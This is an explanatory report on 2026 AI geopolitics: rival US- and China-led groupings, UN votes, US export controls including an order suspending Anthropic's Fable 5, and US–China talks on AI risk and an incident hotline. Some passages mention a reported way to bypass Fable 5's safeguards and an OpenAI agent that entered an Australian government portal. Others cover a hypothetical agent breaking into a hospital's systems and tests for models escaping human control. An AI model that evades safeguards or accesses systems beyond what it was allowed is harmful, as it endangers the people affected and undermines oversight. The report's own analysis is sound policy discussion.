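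Washington appears to have found this hard to accept. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement, telling them that Pax Silica could not coexist with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which relays a Reuters report of 14 August, quotes another line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An American official said the draft was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". It does not name China.

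The State Department had not publicly adopted the draft a week later. The draft was addressed to 35 governments, but only Kazakhstan was known to be in both groupings, so it was probably meant to deter others from joining both. On 13 September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as the only member of both.

Kazakhstan did not sign Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration of 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the State Department's text, lists the seven original members, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as signatories. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and to set up working groups, including one on security. The EU, Germany and Norway did not sign either, and none of them belongs to WAICO, so Kazakhstan's absence is only weak evidence of what could be a first penalty for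 joining WAICO. It would be a better sign of American displeasure if a working group admitted other late joiners but kept Kazakhstan out.

China has not publicly asked its partners to choose. SESEC notes that WAICO claims to be open to any state, and China's embassy in Washington criticised the politicisation of technology when the draft letter leaked. China risks little by being open, because WAICO offers training and a meeting place, and a member that also worked with Washington would learn few secrets there. Pax Silica is meant to protect technology from hostile states, so the United States has a practical reason to worry about members with ties to China. The strength of that reason depends on what Kazakhstan has agreed to do in WAICO, which has so far asked little of its members.

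The letter also weakens Kratsios's claim that the United States does not want to lock customers in. A partner that must leave another organisation to stay in Pax Silica is less free than he promised, even though it is not locked into American products.

### Two resolutions in 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both by consensus. The American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, passed on 21 March with more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese one, on international cooperation in capacity-building, passed on 1 July with more than 140.

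The two resolutions had much in common. The American one also included helping developing countries benefit from AI, and nothing in the Chinese one contradicted the need for safe systems. Most UN members could therefore support both without choosing between safety and access. The UN General Assembly treated them as compatible a year later, when it cited both in the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

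Neither government's text required much of the other. The Chinese resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats could use against American export controls, but the United States could co-sponsor it and keep every control in place. The American text likewise did not require China to open its AI companies to outside testers. The episode shows that the two governments could accept common language while they competed, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept shared limits.

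American support for a Chinese text in 2024 is evidence that the two powers do not automatically block each other. American officials saw some value in supporting it, perhaps because opposing help for poor countries would have lost them votes elsewhere. By 2026 their successors were willing to lose those votes.

### The vote on the UN scientific panel

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The result was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian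 aid.

The United States' closest partners did not join it in opposing the UN's AI panel. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and a group of other countries that included Australia, Israel and South Korea. Those three had followed the United States on supply chains as founding members of Pax Silica, but they disagreed with it about the UN.

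Governments that supported the panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which would have the panel spend more time on the subject where Beijing has the most to offer developing countries. Britain asked it to publish its rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement among members, which would make it harder for any government to influence the results unnoticed.

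Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a senior role at a large state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. He supported the panel itself and had joined the Cypriot statement, so the abstention is not evidence that Ukraine doubted the UN's role in AI.

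The tally also leaves out the 72 members that did not vote, more than a third of the Assembly. Some delegations may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, and others may have been out of the room. A state can also lose its vote if its unpaid UN contributions reach a set limit, and at the same meeting the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to bring their arrears below it. The large majority is good evidence that few governments wanted to oppose the panel openly, but weaker evidence of how many would defend it.

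### Why governments sign or refuse

Governments sign more readily when a text obliges them to do little. The Delhi Declaration got far more endorsements than the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing before release. Part of the gap arises because a summit host asks every guest to sign, while a small group of governments has to look for supporters. But the companies the call would restrict are American and Chinese, and neither government has signed it.

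Signatories can also describe the same text differently. The State Department presents Pax Silica as a coalition for economic and national security. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls the founding declaration non-binding and stresses opportunities for companies and investors. Singapore trades heavily with China, so it has good reason to present its signature as a business decision.

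Refusals are more informative, but a government's stated reason may not be its main one. Britain and the United States appear to have refused the Paris text for nearly opposite reasons. Britain had called it unclear on global governance and weak on national security, so it wanted more attention to some of the gravest risks. The United States gave no comparable list of faults, but Vance's speech suggests that Washington thought there was already too much talk of risk.

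Britain and the United States both endorsed the Delhi Declaration a year after the Paris summit. The Delhi text is no clearer about global governance than the Paris one and names no particular danger to national security, so Britain could have raised the same objections again. Its endorsement makes it more likely that something besides the wording mattered in Paris, such as the wish to stay close to a new American administration. Ministers may also have decided that summit declarations were no longer worth a public quarrel.

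The American change is partly a matter of wording. The Paris statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the new administration was then removing similar language from its own policies. The Delhi text's emphasis on voluntary frameworks suited Washington, but the Paris statement was not binding either.

The setting had also changed. In Paris the administration was three weeks old, and much of the purpose of its visit was to criticise European regulation publicly, so it had less to lose by refusing to sign. In Delhi it was launching programmes to export American AI, and India was both a large market and a partner it wanted to keep away from China. Refusing India's declaration would have spoiled the occasion for very little gain.

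## How dependence on foreign models and chips affects participation

A state that controls a hub that others must use can monitor or block what passes through it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". Banks, for example, arrange many international payments through SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. The United States has used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and US pressure helped get Iranian banks removed from the network. Such pressure works only while the target has no good alternative.

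The United States controls more of these points in AI than any other country. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Other countries buy many of their most advanced chips from American companies.

### Control at each layer

Through export licensing, American officials can see who is buying a chip and refuse the sale. Chips already delivered keep working after a ban, so the ban hurts the buyer gradually, as its machines age and competitors install better ones. Officials also find it harder to track chips after delivery. They had reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments to catch smuggling, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

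The operator of a data centre knows who rents its computers and can end the contract, but the host government may know much less. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Washington can use its control over chips to make operators collect information about their customers.

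Closed models give the supplier the most control. They run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can record what users ask and cut them off within minutes. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. A government with authority over the developer can order it to stop serving a whole country.

Open-weight models give the supplier the least control, since the developer can neither watch nor switch off a downloaded copy.

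### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to fewer customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

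The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

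Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review calls it odd that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries, since the order covered all foreigners. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives asked what facts supported the claim of a military-intelligence risk, and whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process required for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

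The government and the company gave different accounts of the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and find weaknesses in software. It said the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but Gizmodo reports that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in his letter, so outsiders could not tell from it which danger had prompted the order.

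The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with Chinese users. The G7 leaders discussed their "trusted partners" scheme three days later.

Ten more partners, including the EU and Germany, joined Pax Silica on 25 and 26 June, while the models were still unavailable. They had probably started negotiating before the suspension, so it is unlikely to be their main reason for joining, but it did not deter them. Many signatories reportedly wanted reassurance about access, but Leicht concluded that allies could not count on it. In a July commentary that Tanner and colleagues cite, the American policy scholar Cameron Kerry wrote that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI.

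Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The law firm Spencer Fane warned in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the terms of the settlement still needed scrutiny.

The US government can also limit access without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Foreign governments cannot easily plan around such requests, because no published rule specifies which models might be restricted next or what would satisfy Washington.

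### The November rule on chips and data centres

On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule on advanced chips in foreign data centres, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been able to legally rent computers that they were not allowed to buy, and the rule was meant to stop this. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

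Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, describes two main controls. One requires suppliers worldwide to get a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

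The worldwide control also covers chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs American permission if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before sending the chips. This gives Washington a way to learn about rentals between two foreign companies in a third country.

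The other control requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American officials said these countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add more countries. The department also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting.

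Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country licence if exporters meet reporting requirements. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier system in Singapore, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring in chips without a licence but local operators cannot. The exemption has a security rationale, since American officials can supervise and punish American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage over local competitors. It is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's offer in Delhi that American companies would build data centres for other countries to own, because local ownership now makes the chips harder to get in these five countries.

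The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Singapore had been investigating the company since February 2025, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said a key American server maker had given investigators very little information. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that she had discussed the matter with the American deputy secretary of state.

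Singapore did not publicly oppose the new US export controls on advanced semiconductors. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the controls and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They added that they did not condone companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

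Malaysia had more to lose because data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that a six-month disruption could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." The trade ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had explained what it required.

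Malaysia is also writing the American chip controls into its own law. Data centres will have to declare only the chips that are subject to those controls, so a change to the American list could change what a Malaysian company must tell its own government.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him discussing chips made in Malaysia for export, whereas the November rule mainly concerns chips imported for use in data centres. His remarks show that he wants to keep Chinese investment, but they leave unclear how Malaysia will treat data centres with Chinese customers.

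China opposed the rule on 17 November and threatened countermeasures. Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety without mentioning chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models could reduce this dependence, but many of the best ones are Chinese. A ministry can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and keep using it even if the developer's government objects. Nobody can later demand to know the users' nationality, and sensitive data can stay in the country. Chatham House describes a difficult choice for many countries between closed American systems and open Chinese ones, and the June suspension showed how suddenly access to the American systems can end.

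A country has the most freedom with the version it has already downloaded, because the Chinese developer decides whether to release the next one. In DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer notes that rising training costs tempt companies to close their models and charge for them, and she expects stricter Chinese rules on what companies may release. The limits on foreign access that Beijing was reportedly considering would leave existing copies in use, but a country that relied on those copies would fall further behind with each new generation of models.

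Large models also need expensive computers. A government without them has to rent from a cloud company, which can end the contract. A government that buys its own will often need American chips, so a country such as Indonesia may still depend on an American export licence to run a free Chinese model.

Chinese content rules create a different dependence, because developers may release models that retain some of the training that prevents politically sensitive output. Skilled engineers can retrain an open model to reduce the effects of that training. A ministry without such engineers may, without any request from Chinese officials, pass on the model's omissions to schools and public offices.

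American policy could affect Chinese models too. Singh reports that policymakers in Washington have discussed restricting them, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told him developers were worried. An American ban could not remove copies held in Nairobi or Jakarta, but companies there that sell to the United States might avoid using the models.

Chinese developers rely partly on American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim needs confirmation. If it is true and the November rule works as intended, these companies may release weaker models or release them less often. American pressure would then indirectly affect countries that chose Chinese models to avoid it.

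China could gain influence without withholding a model, because governments that build public services on Chinese systems have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who update them. That influence would be weaker than what Washington had over Fable 5 users in June.

### Joining the supplier or building an alternative

Dependent governments may be expected to join the supplier's forum to protect their access. The June additions to Pax Silica are consistent with this, as is Kazakhstan's decision to join both Pax Silica and WAICO. But membership has not protected countries from American controls. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day it was among the five countries listed as needing licences, along with Brazil and Indonesia, which belong to WAICO.

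The rule also affected two other signatories that week, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rule requires licences for chips sent to the Emirates, except in transactions between certain approved companies. It adds that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's easier routes and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

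Membership might still help companies get licences. American officials will judge applications case by case, considering how well a country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Singapore's ties with Washington could help with both. If Singaporean companies get licences much faster than Brazilian ones in 2027, the case for joining will look stronger.

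Malaysia cooperated with the United States on chips without joining Pax Silica. Within a few weeks, it promised to comply with American rules, tightened its own controls and opened talks with Washington. Dependence on foreign chips can therefore lead a government to follow the supplier's chip rules even if it does not support the supplier's forum.

Dependence might instead lead governments to build their own systems and seek rules at the UN. Taiwan wants its own language model partly to reduce its reliance on Chinese ones. The EU's supercomputers, Brazil's joint research projects and the African "AI factory" reflect a similar wish for local alternatives. The EU and Brazil also support the UN's work on AI.

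But most of these governments still cooperate with the suppliers. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles, the EU joined it, and Brazil joined WAICO. Their own systems will reduce their dependence at one layer but may increase their dependence on chips, because a new European supercomputer or Brazilian research centre needs advanced ones.

The UN can do little about access to foreign models and chips. Chatham House says its proposed network of governance forums cannot bind the United States or China or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO. The network could help countries agree on common ways to evaluate models, so that developers in poorer countries would not have to pay for the same certification several times. That would make it easier for them to sell local systems abroad, but it would not get them chips that Washington refused to license.

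The two responses also take different amounts of time. Malaysian data centres had 90 days to deal with the November rule, and a call to Washington was the only useful step in that time. Building a national model or a middle-power coalition takes years. The same government can therefore comply now and plan for independence over the next decade. Its first step depends largely on how soon it could lose access.

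### Safety as a reason for restrictions

Neither restriction was officially about loss of control. The stated reason for the November rule was national security, and the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which the Commerce Department said did not pose the same threat. The June order comes closer to a safety measure, because Anthropic understood it as a response to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as the reason in his letter.

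A ban based on nationality was a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could exploit the same fault. The administration may have chosen it because export law gave it a power it lacked at home, where Trump's executive order ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licences for frontier models. But foreign users could reasonably conclude that Washington's concern was who used the model, and they had no published test results to help them judge whether the danger was serious.

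Anthropic supports government power to block unsafe models but objected to this decision, saying that such decisions should follow a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts and that this one did not. Companies and governments that accept safety controls in general may still resist a particular order if they cannot see the evidence for it.

The suspension also gave Chinese critics an example to support their complaint that the United States stretches the definition of national security to keep technology from others. It did not make other governments reject safety arguments. Several signatories of September's Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing represented countries whose citizens had lost access to Fable 5 in June. Under their proposal, evidence for a restriction would no longer come only from the supplier and its government.

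## Why the United States and China talk about AI risk despite their distrust

The United States and China held official talks on the dangers of AI first in 2024 and again in 2026, although both governments treat AI as a contest they intend to win and each suspects the other of using safety to get ahead. Trump and Xi talked about AI safety in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same day the American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect.

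### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI and the Chinese raised American restrictions. Many of the American participants were dissatisfied, and Geopolitechs reports that some complained privately that Beijing had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials and that the discussion never seriously dealt with frontier models. The Chinese delegation also gained little from the meeting, since the restrictions stayed in place.

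The two presidents issued their statement on nuclear weapons that November, and then the official talks stopped. AI Safety in China describes a two-year freeze on direct government contact over AI safety. During Trump's first year back in office, the two sides treated AI mainly as a matter of chips and computing power. Scholars and companies kept meeting unofficially. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

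Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. They started after about eighteen weeks. Caixin reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks that also covered AI. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the trade consultation mechanism", so he was not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

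In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi confirmed the agreement and promised faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House said the next exchange on AI would take place by November.

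In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

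The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole rather than AI specifically. The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent later added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement confirms this.

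It is unclear whether a separate November round took place, and no results are known. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled it for the 27th and that their trade teams were preparing the agenda and the list of participants. That would put Bessent and He Lifeng in charge again. Either government could also claim that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen had met the November deadline, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

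### Two names for the same dialogue

The White House calls the arrangement the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence".

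Chinese officials still use the term "artificial intelligence". Xinhua reported Xi using it in Shenzhen, almost two months after he supposedly agreed to stop. When Bessent previewed the Shenzhen talks, 凤凰网's headline, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), put the American term, "superintelligence", in quotation marks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked the new name. Xi may have said so in private, but the Chinese government does not use the name in its account of his words.

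Trump's term, "super intelligence," probably helps him at home. He has mocked warnings about AI and dislikes the language of safety, and a new name lets him discuss the risks without seeming to accept his critics' case. The term also suggests a dialogue focused on the most advanced systems, with less room for Chinese complaints about chips.

Beijing has good reasons to keep the term "artificial intelligence" for its talks with Washington. China's own regulations, the name of WAICO and the title of the UN Global Dialogue all use it, so the talks appear to belong to the same effort. The term is also broad enough for a Chinese negotiator to raise export controls without changing the subject. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting American party representatives for more dialogue on AI and criticised the tendency to turn technology into a security issue, according to *Trung Quốc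 lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state radio, VOV.

The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. In May Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers. By November he had added model testing and the risk of misunderstanding. The Chinese announcement in May gave no details of the scope. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken in very broad terms of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

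Some in China, including the think tank CICIR, see the talks as a route to wider rules. Officials have been vaguer, but Xi's support for governance through the UN suggests a similar aim. The US government has ruled this out. Stan quotes Kratsios as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments can call an exchange of views a success while disagreeing about where it should lead. The disagreement will matter if they produce something worth sharing, such as a common testing method, and China wants to take it to the UN.

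### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The company would have to notice the break-in and tell the US government. American officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. If it was, they would contact a designated office in China, where engineers would need enough detail to find the agent and shut it out.

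The two governments have agreed that such a channel should exist, but most of its parts appear to be missing, based on the public record up to mid-November 2026.

| Part | What it requires | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Companies tell their own government about serious incidents | China makes companies register and test models; the American framework for frontier models is voluntary |
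| Threshold | An agreed description of the incidents that call for an alert | The White House has not defined "incident" |
| Contact | An office on each side, with technical staff | Both sides have agreed to a direct channel but have not said who would run it |
| Protection of information | Limits on how the other side may use what it learns | Nothing published |
| Response | Steps that the warned government takes | Nothing published |

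Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the channel could go unused during a serious incident. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia that its agent had entered a government portal, partly because the company had not noticed, and a hotline between governments would not have shortened that delay.

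Specialists disagree about the threshold for an alert. Triolo thinks one could follow whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials would notice a dangerous pattern earlier under Triolo's threshold, but they could also receive so many alerts that they stopped reading them. Under Chan's, the first alert might arrive after people had been hurt.

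Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident without accusing anyone. If terrorists have used an AI model in an attack, the government may have to admit that a company under its authority supplied the model, or ask the other side for intelligence. Sisson thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

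EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A government giving such a warning would be admitting a failure to its main rival. It would have little reason to do that if nobody else had noticed the incident, but a strong reason if the other side had already detected an intrusion and might retaliate. The channel is therefore more likely to work for visible accidents than as a general early-warning system.

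The receiving government would also have to judge whether the explanation was true, because a state could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Technical evidence would make the explanation more believable, but it might also reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

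### Reasons for rivals to cooperate

American officials have spoken most openly about the danger from non-state attackers. If the United States restricts a model that can write cyberattacks and China allows an equally capable one to spread, a criminal group can use the Chinese model. The reverse is also true, and Geopolitechs argues that controls in only one country would therefore collapse. This is a strong argument for cooperation, but a joint limit on proliferation would probably require more change in China, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

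Bessent gave another reason in November, when he said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xiao Qian had raised the same danger in May, saying that a malfunction might look like an attack. Distrust gives the two governments more reason to talk about this danger, because officials who expect an attack are more likely to mistake an accident for one.

The United States also fears slowing down alone. If American agencies review a powerful model before release, Chinese developers gain time to catch up, so Washington wants China to adopt similar checks. The American testing centre CAISI reportedly judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American ones. The draft order that the White House dropped in May included a 90-day review period, which could have used up more than a third of such a lead.

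No American official appears to have given this reason publicly, so it remains an inference, but Trump's statements fit it. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he accepted them, apparently on the condition that they were joint. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In that report, the economist Cui Fan concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, as many Chinese experts already suspected.

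A less flattering explanation is that talking commits the two governments to very little. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and each summit had to produce results. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that the two sides might start with relatively easy subjects such as farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips. Agreeing to keep discussing AI is also easy, because it requires no law or inspections, and it has not stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count those controls among the main threats to the improved relationship.

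The wish for good summit news could explain why the dialogue exists, but not why Bessent so often raised incidents and model testing, which are awkward subjects for a trade negotiator. Staffing will be better evidence of each government's motives than announcements, because a government that assigns engineers to answer the other's alerts probably expects to receive some.

### "AI safety in parallel"

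Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, has developed the most detailed proposal for talks between governments that do not trust each other. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls it "AI safety in parallel". He thinks strong binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and that each country should make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would therefore be domestic.

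Talks would spread knowledge about AI safety. Nobody yet knows how to keep more powerful systems safe, and a safer Chinese model also protects Americans. Sheehan proposes sharing information on emerging threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately escaping human control. American researchers have more experience with such tests, while China has more experience with regulation, including registering models, labelling AI-generated content and setting rules for companion chatbots.

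The talks would also show each side what the other is doing. Without any information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win, and will feel pressure to do the same. He does not expect them to believe each other's promises, but an official who has not worked seriously on a risk will soon run out of answers to detailed questions about it. The Americans would learn how well their Chinese counterparts understood the danger, which is useful even if China's intentions remain uncertain.

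Because tests for dangerous abilities can also reveal how to build those abilities, Sheehan would share a technique only if it made a model much safer and barely more capable. His example is a 25% gain in safety against a 2% gain in capability. If sharing techniques seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, though, and the two governments may judge the same technique differently.

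His argument about mutual awareness assumes that what each side learns will be reassuring, but it may not be. If American officials found that Chinese companies did little testing for loss of control, they might conclude that caution puts their country at a disadvantage. Chinese officials might conclude the same if they learned that an American company had rushed a release. Knowing the truth is still probably safer than guessing, because a government that always assumes the worst will race even when its rival is being careful.

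Sheehan also insists that the two sides must not use the dialogue to trade safeguards for chips. He argues that a country that adopts safeguards only as a concession will do the work badly, and that the Americans should walk away if such a trade is all Chinese officials want. The actual talks make that bargain more likely, because Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI as part of negotiations over tariffs and investment, where negotiators routinely trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. When a reporter asked in October when the new dialogue would first meet, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred her question to "the competent department", Wallstreetcn reports. Discussing AI in trade talks also does little to address the American complaint about Geneva, since trade officials are no more likely than diplomats to know how to test a frontier model and would have to bring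 specialists.

Other analysts expect less than Sheehan does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away. He still sees some value in dialogue to build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content at first with a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

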